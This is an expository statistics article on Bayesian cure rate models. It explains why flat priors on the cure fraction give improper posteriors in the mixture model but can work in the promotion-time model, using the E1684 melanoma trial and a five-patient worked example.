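# Bayesian cure rate models and priors on the fraction that never has the event

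## Survival data in which some people never have the event

Cure rate models describe the time until an event in a population where some members will never have it. The standard example is cancer surgery, after which some patients relapse within months, some after years, and some never. The share that never has the event is the cure fraction, written π. The name comes from medicine, but the same arithmetic applies to any event that can happen only once, with π as the probability that it never happens. Everyone outside the cure fraction is susceptible, meaning that they will have the event if followed for long enough.

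Estimating π is difficult because nobody observes it directly. A patient who has gone eight years without a relapse may be cured or may relapse in year nine, and the record at the time of analysis is the same in either case. The prior on π can therefore strongly affect the estimate, so Bayesian versions of these models need more care than most.

### Event times, censoring and the trial E1684

An event time runs from a fixed starting point, such as diagnosis or surgery, to the event of interest. Many event times are still unknown when the analysis begins, usually because the study closed first, the patient lost touch with the clinic, or something else made further follow-up impossible (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*). Such patients are censored, meaning the analyst knows only that they had not had the event when last observed. They may have it later, or never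 have it. Standard methods assume that censoring is unrelated to prognosis, which is false when patients leave a trial because they are getting worse.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The usual estimate from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which is the product of the estimated chances of getting past each successive event time. In a study of five patients, suppose one dies at year 1, one leaves at year 2, one dies at year 3, and two are still alive when the study closes at year 6. The curve drops to 4/5 at year 1. It does not move at year 2, but the number still under observation falls from four to three. One of those three dies at year 3, so the curve drops to 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53 and stays there until year 6.

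The flat stretch at the end of the survival curve is called a plateau. It may reflect a cure fraction if the data include several hundred patients, but five patients are too few to tell.

Much of the Bayesian work on cure models uses E1684, a melanoma trial run by the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group in the United States. Between 1984 and 1990, it enrolled patients who had had surgery for high-risk melanoma and assigned them to either high-dose interferon or observation alone. *Adjuvant therapy for melanoma* (De Takats, Williams and Hawkins, 1998) reports that 287 patients were randomised, with a median follow-up of 6.9 years. *Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction* (Li, Li and Chen, 2024) analyses the 284 patients with complete records, 144 on interferon and 140 under observation. Of these 284 patients, 174 died and 110 were censored, with a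 median survival of 2.91 years, according to *Bayesian Analysis and Applications of a Model for Survival Data* (Tong, 2002).

Those figures are for overall survival, where the event is death. Other papers on the same 284 patients count relapse as the event, so their totals differ. *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (2013), for example, has 196 relapses. The medians below come from Li and colleagues. The cure fractions, with 95% confidence intervals, are maximum likelihood estimates by Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*.

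| E1684 | Observation | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Median overall survival, years | 2.67 | 3.82 |
| Cure fraction, overall survival | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.41) | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) |
| Median relapse-free survival, years | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| Cure fraction, relapse-free survival | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.33) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.43) |

It is tempting to read the cure fraction straight off the raw counts, since 110 of 284 patients, or 39%, had not died. But some of those 110 will die of melanoma after the study closed. The fitted values for overall survival, averaged over the two arms, come to about 33%. (The gap between the arms is itself shaky. According to *Adjuvant Approaches in Fully Resected Stage III and IV Cutaneous Melanoma*, the benefit in overall survival seemed to disappear when follow-up was twice as long.)

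Ibrahim and colleagues place the start of the plateau at about five years in melanoma trials of this kind. A plateau does not necessarily show that some patients are cured. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, point out that a Kaplan–Meier curve can end well above zero by chance when no one is cured, and how to interpret a plateau depends heavily on the length of follow-up.

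In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) raise the more basic objection that everyone eventually dies, so a cure fraction for overall survival cannot be literally true. This seems right, but it is a limited problem for E1684, where the patients' mean age was 47, because few people of that age die of other causes within seven years. Li and colleagues define a cured patient as one who will not die "for a sufficiently long period of time", and that is the sensible way to read the 0.25 and 0.40 in the table.

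Counting only relapses as events does not remove the difficulty, because patients who die in remission can no longer relapse. Putter and Andersen show this with 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. Patients over 30 died in remission at about twice the rate of younger ones, and many did not live long enough to relapse. A cure model that treated the 343 deaths as censored gave cure fractions of 0.87 for the older patients and 0.84 for the younger ones, so the older patients looked, if anything, slightly more likely to be cured.

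### The mixture cure model

The idea goes back to Boag in 1949. Boag collected records from English cancer centres and found that the survival times of patients who died followed a regular distribution. Boag reasoned that a group treated early in the disease would show a similar distribution of deaths, but that many people in it would still be alive and free of symptoms ten years later. Boag fitted a model of this form to data on 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated the cure fraction at 0.30, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.48. Berkson and Gage took up the model in 1952, and many papers credit them with it.

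In the mixture cure model each person is cured with probability π, and a cured person's event time is infinite. A susceptible person's event time comes from the latency distribution, which has density f_u(t) and a survival function S_u(t) that falls to zero. There are two ways to be free of the event at time t, being cured or being susceptible and not yet having had it, and their probabilities add:

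S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t)

As t grows, S_u(t) goes to zero and S(t) levels off at π, the plateau. Suppose π = 0.3 and half of the susceptible people are still event-free. Then S(t) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Fitting the model requires its likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameters. A patient who had the event at time t must have been susceptible, and contributes

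(1 − π)f_u(t).

A patient censored at time t may have been either, and contributes

π + (1 − π)S_u(t).

The likelihood is the product of these contributions over all patients. For overall survival in E1684, it has 174 factors of the form (1 − π)f_u(t) and 110 of the form π + (1 − π)S_u(t). The sum in each censored factor makes a large π hard to distinguish from a latency distribution with a long tail, because either one makes a long event-free record likely.

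When π varies with treatment or age, analysts usually model its logit, log(π/(1 − π)), as a weighted sum of those variables. The logit maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole real line, so the weights can take any value. A cure fraction of 0.3 has a logit of −0.85, and a cure fraction close to zero has a large negative logit.

The same ingredients give the probability that a particular censored patient is cured. Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of being cured, multiplies it by the probability of being event-free at t if cured (which is 1), and divides by the overall probability of being event-free at t:

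P(cured | no event by t) = π / (π + (1 − π)S_u(t))

With π = 0.3, the probability that a person who is still event-free will never have the event is 0.3 at the start of follow-up. It rises to 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 when half of susceptible people remain event-free (S_u(t) = 0.5), and to 0.3/0.37 = 0.81 when a tenth do.

The denominator is S(t), so the formula divides the height of the plateau by the height of the survival curve at time t. Maller and colleagues estimate this ratio from the Kaplan–Meier curve. In E1684, median survival was 2.67 years under observation and 3.82 years on interferon. A patient who had survived to the median, where S(t) is 0.5, therefore had a probability of being cured of about 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 under observation and 0.40/0.5 = 0.80 on interferon. These estimates are rough, and replacing 0.25 with the ends of its confidence interval gives a range of 0.24 to 0.82 for the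 observation arm. Maller and colleagues describe a study of more than 10.5 million cancer cases in which Engels and colleagues (2021) used the formula to help judge which cancer patients could reasonably receive an organ transplant.

### The promotion-time cure model

The other standard model is based on the tumour cells that remain after treatment. Yin and Ibrahim (2005), in *Cure rate models*, trace it to Yakovlev and colleagues (1993) and its Bayesian formulation to Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha (1999). A patient has N cells left after treatment, each of which could grow into a new tumour. N follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent occurrences. The cells take independent random times to produce a detectable tumour, and F(t) is the probability that a given cell has done so by time t. The patient relapses when the first of these tumours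 becomes detectable, and never relapses if N = 0.

The survival function follows in two steps. With exactly k cells, the patient is event-free at t only if all k are still undetectable, which has probability (1 − F(t))^k. Weighting by the Poisson probability of each k and adding up gives

S(t) = Σ e^(−θ) (θ^k / k!) (1 − F(t))^k = e^(−θ) × e^(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t)),

where the middle step is the power series for the exponential function. F(t) rises to 1, so the curve levels off at exp(−θ). This is the probability that N = 0, and so it is the cure fraction. If θ = 1.2, then π = 0.30, and at the time when F(t) = 0.5 the survival function stands at exp(−0.6) = 0.55.

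The formula holds for any event set off by the first of an unknown number of latent causes, whether or not those causes are cells. One can also use it simply as a convenient curve with a plateau, without assuming that latent causes exist.

Differentiating gives the likelihood. A patient with an event at t contributes θf(t)exp(−θF(t)), where f is the density belonging to F, and a patient censored at t contributes exp(−θF(t)). With d events, the product over all patients is

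θ^d × (product of f(t) over the events) × exp(−θ × sum of F(t) over all patients).

No factor contains a sum here, unlike in the mixture model. The hazard, the rate of events among people who have not yet had one, is θf(t). Two groups with different θ and the same F therefore have hazards in a constant ratio. Many survival methods rely on this property, called proportional hazards, and Tong lists its absence from the mixture model as a drawback. Variables such as treatment and age enter through log θ, which again can take any real value.

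For all that, the promotion-time model is a mixture model in different notation. Adding and subtracting exp(−θ) gives

exp(−θF(t)) = exp(−θ) + (1 − exp(−θ))S_u(t), with S_u(t) = (exp(−θF(t)) − exp(−θ)) / (1 − exp(−θ)).

This S_u(t) equals 1 at time zero, where F is 0, and falls to 0 as F rises to 1, so it is a valid latency distribution, and the cure fraction is π = exp(−θ). With θ = 1.2 and F(t) = 0.5, S_u(t) is 0.35. This is lower than 1 − F(t) = 0.5 because F describes a single cell, whereas a susceptible patient may have several and relapses when the first one activates. Conversely, any survival curve with a plateau at π has the promotion-time form with θ = −log π and F(t) = log S(t)/log π.

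The promotion-time and mixture models differ in how their parameters are linked. In the promotion-time model, θ appears in both the cure fraction and S_u(t), so for a fixed F, a larger θ means fewer cured patients and earlier relapses among the rest. In the mixture model, an analyst can change π without changing the latency distribution.

### Priors, posteriors and infinite mass

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product so that it integrates to 1 gives the posterior, which expresses what the analyst believes after seeing the data. The rescaling is possible only if the product has a finite integral.

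Suppose a machine breaks down at an unknown constant rate λ per year, so it lasts at least t years with probability exp(−λt). The prior density for λ is exp(−λ), which integrates to 1 over all positive λ. A prior like this, with a finite integral, is called proper. If the machine is still running after two years, the likelihood is exp(−2λ). The prior times the likelihood is exp(−3λ), which integrates to 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 gives the posterior density 3exp(−3λ), which has a mean of 1/3 of a breakdown per year.

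Now suppose the analyst wants to favour no value of λ and chooses a uniform density for log λ over the whole real line. This prior is improper because its total mass is infinite. In terms of λ, its density is 1/λ. If the machine broke down at exactly two years, the likelihood is λexp(−2λ), and multiplying it by the prior gives exp(−2λ), which integrates to 1/2. The posterior is therefore 2exp(−2λ), which is a proper distribution.

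If the machine is still running at two years, however, the product is exp(−2λ)/λ. Near zero this behaves like 1/λ, so its integral is infinite and no rescaling can make it 1. The posterior is therefore improper and defines no probabilities, mean or interval. As log λ goes to minus infinity, the likelihood tends to 1 instead of 0, so it barely reduces the prior's infinite mass there. Observing a single breakdown is enough to prevent this. A proper prior also prevents it, because this likelihood never exceeds 1 and the product therefore cannot have more mass than the prior.

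Survival analysts use "improper" in a second, harmless sense. Maller and colleagues apply it to the distribution of event times in a population with a cure fraction, because the probabilities of all finite times add up to only 1 − π. The remaining π is the probability that the event never happens, so the total is still 1.

Yin and Ibrahim report that a flat prior on the coefficients that determine the logit of π or the logarithm of θ always gives an improper posterior in the mixture cure model. In the promotion-time model the posterior can be proper, even though either model's survival curve can be rewritten as the other's. A flat prior is the natural improper prior for these coefficients, and improper priors are popular because they look neutral and do no harm in many models.

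## Why a flat prior fails in the mixture cure model

Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha proved the impropriety result in their 1999 paper on the promotion-time model. As Tong states the theorem, each patient's cure fraction π depends on a list of covariates x, such as treatment, age and sex, through a binomial regression π = G(x′β), where β is the list of coefficients, x′β is the weighted sum of the covariates, and G is any continuous distribution function. If G is the logistic function, x′β is the logit of π, as before. If β has a flat prior, the posterior is always improper, whatever the prior on the parameters of the latency distribution.

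The flat prior fails however many patients there are and however long they are followed, even if the latency distribution is known exactly. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof with a single cure fraction

Suppose first that every patient has the same π, and write η for its logit. With d events, the likelihood given earlier becomes

L = (1 − π)^d × (product of f_u(t) over the events) × (product of π + (1 − π)S_u(t) over the censored patients).

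Compare this with L₀, the likelihood of an ordinary survival model in which everyone is susceptible:

L₀ = (product of f_u(t) over the events) × (product of S_u(t) over the censored patients).

Each censored factor in L is at least as large as the matching factor in L₀, because π + (1 − π)S_u exceeds S_u by π(1 − S_u), which cannot be negative. Therefore

L ≥ (1 − π)^d L₀.

When η is below zero, π is below 1/2, so L is at least L₀/2^d, a positive number that does not depend on η. A flat prior has infinite mass on η below zero, so the product of prior and likelihood has an infinite integral. This holds for every latency distribution that makes L₀ positive, so the integral is still infinite after averaging over latency distributions, with any prior on them.

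In the far left tail, L levels off at L₀. Li and colleagues note the same limit in their version of the model, which becomes an ordinary Weibull regression (a standard survival model without a cure fraction) as π goes to 0.

The right tail causes no trouble. There 1 − π is smaller than e^(−η) and no censored factor exceeds 1, so L is at most e^(−dη) times the product of the f_u(t). The integral of e^(−dη) from zero to infinity is 1/d, which is finite as soon as there is one event. (With no events at all, this end fails too.)

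For a numerical case, return to the five patients used for the Kaplan–Meier curve, with deaths at years 1 and 3, one departure at year 2 and two survivors at year 6. Suppose the analyst knows that half of susceptible patients die within two years and that S_u(t) = 2^(−t/2). Then S_u is 0.5 for the patient who left and 0.125 for each of the two survivors. Apart from a constant, the likelihood is

(1 − π)² × (0.5 + 0.5π) × (0.125 + 0.875π)².

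The likelihood peaks at 0.0594, near π = 0.48, and falls to 0.0078 at π = 0, so the data favour a cure fraction of about a half over no cure by 7.6 to 1. But the likelihood stays at about 0.0078 for every logit below about −7, so each further unit of logit in that direction adds about 0.0078 to the integral.

Truncating the flat prior makes the posterior proper, but wider limits put more of the posterior on cure fractions near zero. If the prior is uniform on logits from −10 to 10, 18% of the posterior lies on cure fractions below 1%. The share is 50% with limits of −30 and 30, and 97% with limits of −1,000 and 1,000. The data are the same each time, and nobody has a reason to prefer one pair of limits to another.

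The two tails differ because a single death rules out a cure fraction of one, but no finite follow-up can rule out a cure fraction of zero, since the censored patients might all have died later. A long plateau in the survival curve makes that very improbable, but its likelihood stays above zero. A flat prior puts infinite mass in that tail, so the posterior mass there is also infinite.

### Covariates and the intercept

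The same bound covers the regression. Replacing each censored factor by S_u removes β from all of them, and what remains is

L ≥ (product of 1 − π over the events) × L₀,

where π now differs between patients. For the integral over β to diverge, there must be a direction in which the coefficients can run to infinity while every patient who had the event becomes certain to have been susceptible. An intercept, the constant term of the regression, always supplies one: as it falls, everybody's π falls together.

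Suppose the covariates are an intercept, a treatment indicator equal to 0 or 1, and age, standardised to lie between −3 and 3. Let the treatment and age coefficients each range from −1 to 1. Together they add at most 1 + 3 = 4 to any patient's logit, so every patient has π below 1/2 when the intercept is below −4. This region of coefficients has a cross-section of area 4 and infinite length, so its volume is infinite. With the 174 deaths in E1684, L is at least L₀/2^174, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ L₀, throughout the region. This bound is tiny, but it is constant over an infinite volume. It also rises quickly as the intercept falls, and exceeds 99% of L₀ once the intercept is below −14.

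Tong's statement of the theorem does not mention an intercept, and without one the result can fail. Let standardised age be the only covariate, with coefficient b, and suppose one patient at age +1 and one at age −1 have the event. As b grows in either direction, the model makes one of them almost certain to be cured, although both had the event. The product of their two factors is 1/((1 + e^b)(1 + e^(−b))), which integrates to 1 over all b, so the posterior of b is proper for a given latency distribution. This exception matters little in practice, since a model without an intercept forces π to be 1/2 at average age. The usual specification is a logistic regression with an intercept, which *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models* (Yin and Ibrahim, 2005) also uses.

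Logistic regression has a better-known failure of the same type. *Posteriors with unbounded parameters*, a section of the manual for the statistical software Stan, describes data in which one covariate is positive for exactly the units whose outcome is 1. The fit keeps improving as that covariate's coefficient grows, so there is no maximum likelihood estimate, and the posterior under a flat prior is improper. The mixture cure model resembles a logistic regression in which the analyst sees only one of the two outcomes, because nobody can observe a cure.

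The failure is harder to spot in the mixture cure model than in models of a yes-or-no outcome. For yes-or-no models, Chen and Shao (2001) showed that the conditions for a proper posterior under a flat prior overlap with those for the existence of a maximum likelihood estimate, according to *Necessary and sufficient conditions for posterior propriety for generalized linear mixed models* (2023). Sensible estimates from software therefore give an analyst some assurance about the posterior as well. They give no such assurance in the mixture cure model. The likelihood for the five patients has a maximum at π = 0.48, and E1684 has estimates of 0.25 and 0.40 with confidence intervals, yet the flat-prior posterior is improper for both datasets.

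### Why an earlier trial does not help

The power prior brings in data from an earlier study by raising that study's likelihood to a power a0 between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by an initial prior. The earlier patients count as much as the current ones when a0 = 1 and hardly at all when a0 is near 0. In the mixture cure model, the power prior can still be improper if the initial prior is flat, even though the earlier study adds information.

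In the mixture cure model, a power prior that starts from a flat prior on β is always improper, by a theorem in Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha that Tong also states. Using this power prior as the prior for a new study also gives an improper posterior.

Both halves of the theorem follow from the bound already derived. As π goes to 0, the earlier study's likelihood levels off at a positive number. Raising that number to the power a0 leaves it positive, so the power prior keeps the flat prior's infinite mass in the left tail. The new study's likelihood also levels off at a positive number, so the posterior has infinite mass there too. Giving a0 its own prior, as the theorem allows, does not help, because the integral diverges at every value of a0.

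The analyses of E1684 could draw on a large earlier trial, E1673, which had 650 melanoma patients, of whom 393 died and 257 were censored. At a0 = 0.29, one of the values Tong uses, the deaths in E1673 contribute a factor of (1 − π)^114 when all patients share one π. This factor makes the right tail fall even faster, though a single death would have been enough, and it does nothing to the left tail. In the promotion-time model, the same construction can yield a proper prior, which was one of the reasons Bayesian users were drawn to that model.

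### Flat on which scale?

A flat prior on the logit looks like an expression of ignorance, but so does a uniform prior on π itself, and the uniform prior works. The two disagree about very small cure fractions. A small step dη on the logit scale corresponds to a step of π(1 − π)dη in π, so a density that is constant in η becomes

1/(π(1 − π))

as a density in π. The interval from 0.001 to 0.01 is 2.3 units long on the logit scale, about as long as the interval from 0.24 to 0.76. The flat prior gives those two intervals the same weight. It gives the same weight again to the interval from 0.0001 to 0.001, and so on without end.

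The standard priors on the cure fraction π are all Beta distributions, with density proportional to π^(a−1)(1 − π)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is uniform on π, and Beta(0, 0) is flat on the logit of π. Beta(1/2, 1/2) is Jeffreys' prior, a common default for a proportion that can be counted directly. Near π = 0 the cure model's likelihood is roughly constant, so the posterior behaves like π^(a−1), which has a finite integral only if a > 0. Near π = 1 the d observed events add d to the exponent of 1 − π, so the integral there is finite even with b = 0 once an event has occurred.

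Beta(0, 0) has worked reasonably well as a prior for ordinary proportions. If an analyst could see that k patients were cured and d were not, the posterior density would be proportional to π^(k−1)(1 − π)^(d−1), which is proper if k and d are both at least 1. In a cure model, k is unknown and may be zero. The three censored patients in the example could each be cured or susceptible, which gives eight combinations. Seven include at least one cured patient, so their terms in the posterior have a factor of π and finite integrals. The term for the eighth, in which all three are susceptible, has no such factor and its integral is infinite, so the posterior is improper.

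The table compares six priors using the data from the five patients, with the latency distribution again assumed known. The normal priors are on the logit and have mean zero.

| Prior | Prior probability that π is below 1% | Posterior probability that π is below 1% | Posterior mean of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on π | 1% | 0.2% | 0.47 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 6% | 2% | 0.44 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 32% | 25% | 0.32 |
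| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 48% | 79% | 0.09 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 48% | 83% | 0.07 |
| Flat on the logit, Beta(0, 0) | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give nearly the same answer, which is reassuring for a sample of five. Beta(0.01, 0.01) is also proper, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it still has most of the improper prior's defect and gives a posterior mean of 0.09 from data whose likelihood peaks at 0.48.

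### Vague normal priors

The usual remedy is to replace the flat prior with a wide normal one, which is proper. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (2026), citing Lindley (1972), states that a proper prior is in principle enough even under partial identification, where the data could not determine every parameter however many patients there were. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, a set of worked examples in Stan, recommends proper priors in every case.

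The priors in common use are wide. Li and colleagues give each coefficient in the cure part of the model a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100 (a standard deviation of 10). The R package described in *bayesCureRateModel* (2024), which covers a broader family of cure models, uses the same prior by default for its regression coefficients. Yin and Ibrahim used a variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100) for a family of models that includes the mixture model.

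A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 on the logit of the cure fraction π strongly favors extreme values of π, although analysts call such priors vague or noninformative. A cure fraction of 1% has a logit of −4.6 and one of 99% has a logit of 4.6, so each is only 0.046 standard deviations from the mean. About 48% of the prior mass lies below the first and 48% above the second. The prior therefore puts roughly 96% of its mass on almost nobody or almost everybody being cured, and less than 4% on all the cure fractions a clinician might consider plausible.

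A prior standard deviation of 10 on the logit scale still puts 65% of the mass for the cure fraction outside the range from 1% to 99%. Covariates increase this share because each coefficient adds variance. If a patient's logit is the sum of three such coefficients, its prior standard deviation is √300, or 17.3, and the share rises to 79%. The prior also gives substantial weight to implausibly large effects. A treatment coefficient of 10, one standard deviation from zero, multiplies the odds of cure by about 22,000.

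This explains the posterior means in the table. With a standard deviation of 100, the prior favours a π below 1% over a π between 1% and 99% by 13 to 1, and the two deaths practically rule out values above 99%. The average likelihood over the middle range is only about 2.8 times the likelihood below 1%, so the posterior still favours a π below 1%, where almost nobody is cured, by nearly 5 to 1 (13/2.8). Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 1,000 would multiply the prior odds by ten. As the standard deviation grows without limit, the prior approaches the flat prior and these odds go to infinity.

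The *Problematic Posteriors* chapter of Stan's manual warns that with too broad a prior "the resolution is in theory only". The chapter is mainly about computation, but the five-patient example shows that inference can suffer even when the computation is exact. By contrast, for metastatic melanoma, *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework to utilize multiple survival datasets* (2024) uses a normal prior on the logit that leaves about a 1% chance of a cure fraction above 0.7, and calls it relatively weak. A normal prior on the logit with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 makes that chance almost 50%.

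Against all this, vague normal priors often give good results. In Li and colleagues' simulations, with 200 patients in each arm and no maximum follow-up, a standard deviation of 10 worked well, and their 95% intervals contained the true values about 94% of the time. Yin and Ibrahim fitted their family to E1690, a later melanoma trial with 427 patients and an obvious plateau. When they raised the standard deviation of the coefficients from 100 to 1,000, the posterior mean of the intercept moved from 0.526 to 0.530. (Stability of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks if the simulation never visits the left tail.)

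Larger samples can explain such results. Suppose there are fifty patients, ten with the same data as each of the earlier five, and the latency distribution is still known. The likelihood ratio rises from 7.6 to 7.6 to the tenth power, or about 650 million. Under a normal prior with standard deviation 100, the posterior probability that π is below 1% is about one in five million. Raising the standard deviation to 1,000 increases that probability to about one in 500,000, a difference nobody would notice. A flat prior would still give an improper posterior.

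That calculation depends heavily on knowing the latency distribution, which real analysts have to estimate. Suppose it is exponential, with a constant but unknown death rate. The five patients had two deaths in a combined 18 years of observation, so a model with no cure and a mean survival of nine years fits them well. Its likelihood is more than 90% of the maximum over all combinations of cure fraction and death rate. With fifty patients in the same pattern, having to estimate the latency distribution reduces the evidence for a cure fraction from 650 million to 1 to about 2 to 1, far too little to outweigh prior odds of 13 to 1 that almost nobody is cured.

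## When a flat prior works in the promotion-time cure model

In the promotion-time model, survival is exp(−θF(t)), and the usual flat prior is a uniform density for log θ over the real line. A single integral shows that this prior gives a proper posterior if F is known and at least one patient has had the event.

Write A for the sum of F(t) over all patients and d for the number of events. The likelihood is then θ^d exp(−θA), times the product of f(t) over the events. A density that is constant in log θ is 1/θ as a density in θ, so the integral of prior times likelihood is

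(product of f(t) over the events) × ∫ θ^(d−1) exp(−θA) dθ = Γ(d) × (product of f(t) over the events) / A^d,

where Γ(d) is (d − 1)!. This is finite whenever d is at least 1. With no events the integrand behaves like 1/θ near zero and the integral diverges, because nothing in the data counts against everybody being cured.

The posterior of θ is a gamma distribution with mean d/A, and the posterior mean of the cure fraction π = exp(−θ) is (A/(A + 1))^d. For the five patients used earlier, suppose F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/2), so half of the cells produce a detectable tumour within two years. Then A = 0.29 + 0.50 + 0.65 + 0.875 + 0.875 = 3.19. With two deaths, the posterior mean is 0.63 for θ and 0.58 for π. The posterior probability that π is below 1% is about seven in a million. A normal prior on log θ with a standard deviation of 100 gives almost the same answer, whereas in the mixture model the same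 prior on the logit of π lowered the posterior mean of π to 0.07.

A flat prior is safer in the promotion-time model than in the mixture model because only in the promotion-time model does a smaller π necessarily mean earlier relapses. With F fixed, the chance of being event-free at year 6 is exp(−0.875θ), which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at θ = 20.

### The theorem and its conditions

Real analyses have covariates and an unknown F. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha proved propriety for a Weibull F, and Tong extended the proof to the log-logistic, Gompertz and gamma distributions. Each of these has two parameters, α and λ, which between them set the shape and speed of F. With a flat prior on all the regression coefficients, Tong's conditions for the log-logistic and gamma cases, which match the Weibull ones, are:

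- The patients who had the event include as many linearly independent lists of covariates as there are coefficients.
- λ has a proper prior.
- α has a prior proportional to α^(ν₀−1) exp(−τ₀α), with τ₀ above 0 and ν₀ above −d.

The last condition allows an improper prior on α. With ν₀ = 0, for example, the prior density behaves like 1/α near zero, so it has infinite mass there.

The proof bounds the integral of the likelihood over the regression coefficients. A patient with an event at t contributes θf(t)exp(−θF(t)), which equals f(t)/F(t) times x exp(−x), with x = θF(t). The function x exp(−x) never exceeds 1/e, and for a Weibull distribution f(t)/F(t) never exceeds α/t. If we pick one event per coefficient, with linearly independent covariates, we can use those patients' values of log θ as the coordinates for the integral. Each of these patients' contributions then integrates to exactly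 f(t)/F(t). Every other event contributes at most α/(et), and every censored patient at most 1. The integral over the coefficients is therefore at most a constant times α^d, where d is the number of events. The prior on α makes this bound integrable, and since the bound does not involve λ, a proper prior on λ is enough to make the posterior proper.

For the Gompertz distribution, Tong gives two versions of the theorem. One requires a proper prior on λ and the other requires a proper prior on α, so the analyst can choose which prior to leave improper.

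The condition on covariates can fail in ordinary data. Suppose every relapse in a trial occurs in the observation arm. As the treatment coefficient goes to minus infinity, each treated patient's probability of cure approaches one. This fits the data, so the likelihood levels off at a positive value, and with a flat prior the posterior is improper. Adding an indicator for any small subgroup without events has the same effect.

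The theorem also covers the power prior, which failed in the mixture model. With F known and one coefficient, raising the likelihood of an earlier trial with d₀ events to the power a0 gives log θ a proper prior for any fixed a0 above zero. If a0 is unknown, the integral over θ grows like 1/(a0d₀) as a0 approaches zero, so the prior on a0 must go to zero there. Tong uses a Beta distribution for a0 and requires its first parameter to exceed the number of coefficients. A uniform prior has a first parameter of 1, so it fails this condition even with one coefficient.

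Later papers often drop the conditions. In *Cure rate models*, Yin and Ibrahim call the posterior for the coefficients "always proper", although their other 2005 paper, *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models*, mentions "mild conditions". Tong introduces the Weibull result as holding whether or not the prior on the timing parameters is proper. The exponential distribution, a Weibull with α = 1, shows that this cannot be right in general.

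### The prior on timing

Let F be exponential with rate λ, so F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt). With a flat prior on log θ, integrating out θ leaves

Γ(d) λ^d exp(−λ × sum of the event times) / (sum of 1 − exp(−λt) over all patients)^d.

When λ is small, 1 − exp(−λt) is close to λt, so the factors of λ^d cancel and the expression tends to Γ(d)/T^d, where T is the total time under observation. Because this limit is positive and a prior proportional to 1/λ, which is flat on log λ, has infinite mass near λ = 0, the posterior is improper again under that prior.

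For the five patients, T is 18 years and the limit is 1/324, or 0.0031. The integrated likelihood peaks at only 0.0033, near λ = 0.15, so the data hardly distinguish a rate of 0.15 a year from a rate of practically zero. If the prior on log λ is truncated from below, the posterior mean of π depends on the cutoff. It is 0.33 if λ must exceed 0.01 a year, 0.16 if the cutoff is 0.0001, and 0.06 if it is 10⁻¹⁰.

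As λ falls toward zero, θ rises to compensate, so the hazard θλexp(−λt) approaches a constant of about two deaths per 18 years and the cure fraction exp(−θ) goes to zero. The limit is an exponential survival model in which everyone is susceptible. The mixture model reaches the same limit when π alone goes to zero. In the promotion-time model, λ has to fall while θ rises, and a proper prior on λ prevents this by putting little mass on very small rates.

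How little depends on the prior. Suppose log λ has a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Nearly half its mass lies on rates below one per century. Combined with the flat prior on log θ, it gives a proper posterior in which the five patients' mean cure fraction is about 0.01. With λ fixed at the rate used above, the mean was 0.58. The theorem guarantees that the posterior exists, and that is all it guarantees. (A larger trial with a long plateau would be much less sensitive.)

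An analyst can also put the restriction on θ. Kim, Xi and Chen (2009), in *A New Latent Cure Rate Marker Model for Survival Data*, sort patients into risk groups, each with its own θ, and let covariates determine the probability of belonging to each group. They allow a prior proportional to 1/λ for the activation rate λ in every time interval, and a flat prior on the coefficients that affect timing. These choices require that the prior on the largest θ fall off exponentially, that every interval contain an event, and that the event covariates have full rank in at least one interval.

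The reason is easiest to see with a single group and exponential F. If θ has a prior proportional to θ^(a−1) exp(−bθ), the denominator of the integrated likelihood becomes (A + b)^(d+a). This no longer goes to zero as λ does, and the numerator keeps its factor of λ^d, so the integrated likelihood times 1/λ is integrable. Setting a = b = 1 gives the density exp(−θ), which is the uniform prior on π. With that prior and 1/λ for the rate, the posterior for the five patients is proper and has a mean cure fraction of 0.39.

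### What a flat prior on log θ means for the cure fraction

Even where it is safe, the flat prior on log θ is not neutral about π. Since θ = −log π, a density that is constant in log θ becomes

1/(π|log π|)

as a density in π. This goes to infinity at both ends and has infinite mass at both. Near π = 1, |log π| is close to 1 − π, so the prior behaves like the flat prior on the logit. Near π = 0 it is milder by the factor |log π|, but the integral still diverges, very slowly.

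The prior is also lopsided. On the log θ scale, the interval of cure fractions from 0.1% to 1% has length 0.41, the one from 24% to 76% has length 1.65, and the one from 99% to 99.9% has length 2.31. The prior therefore gives the highest interval nearly six times as much weight as the lowest, which is unlikely to reflect a clinician's uncertainty about melanoma. A flat prior on the logit would give those two intervals equal weight.

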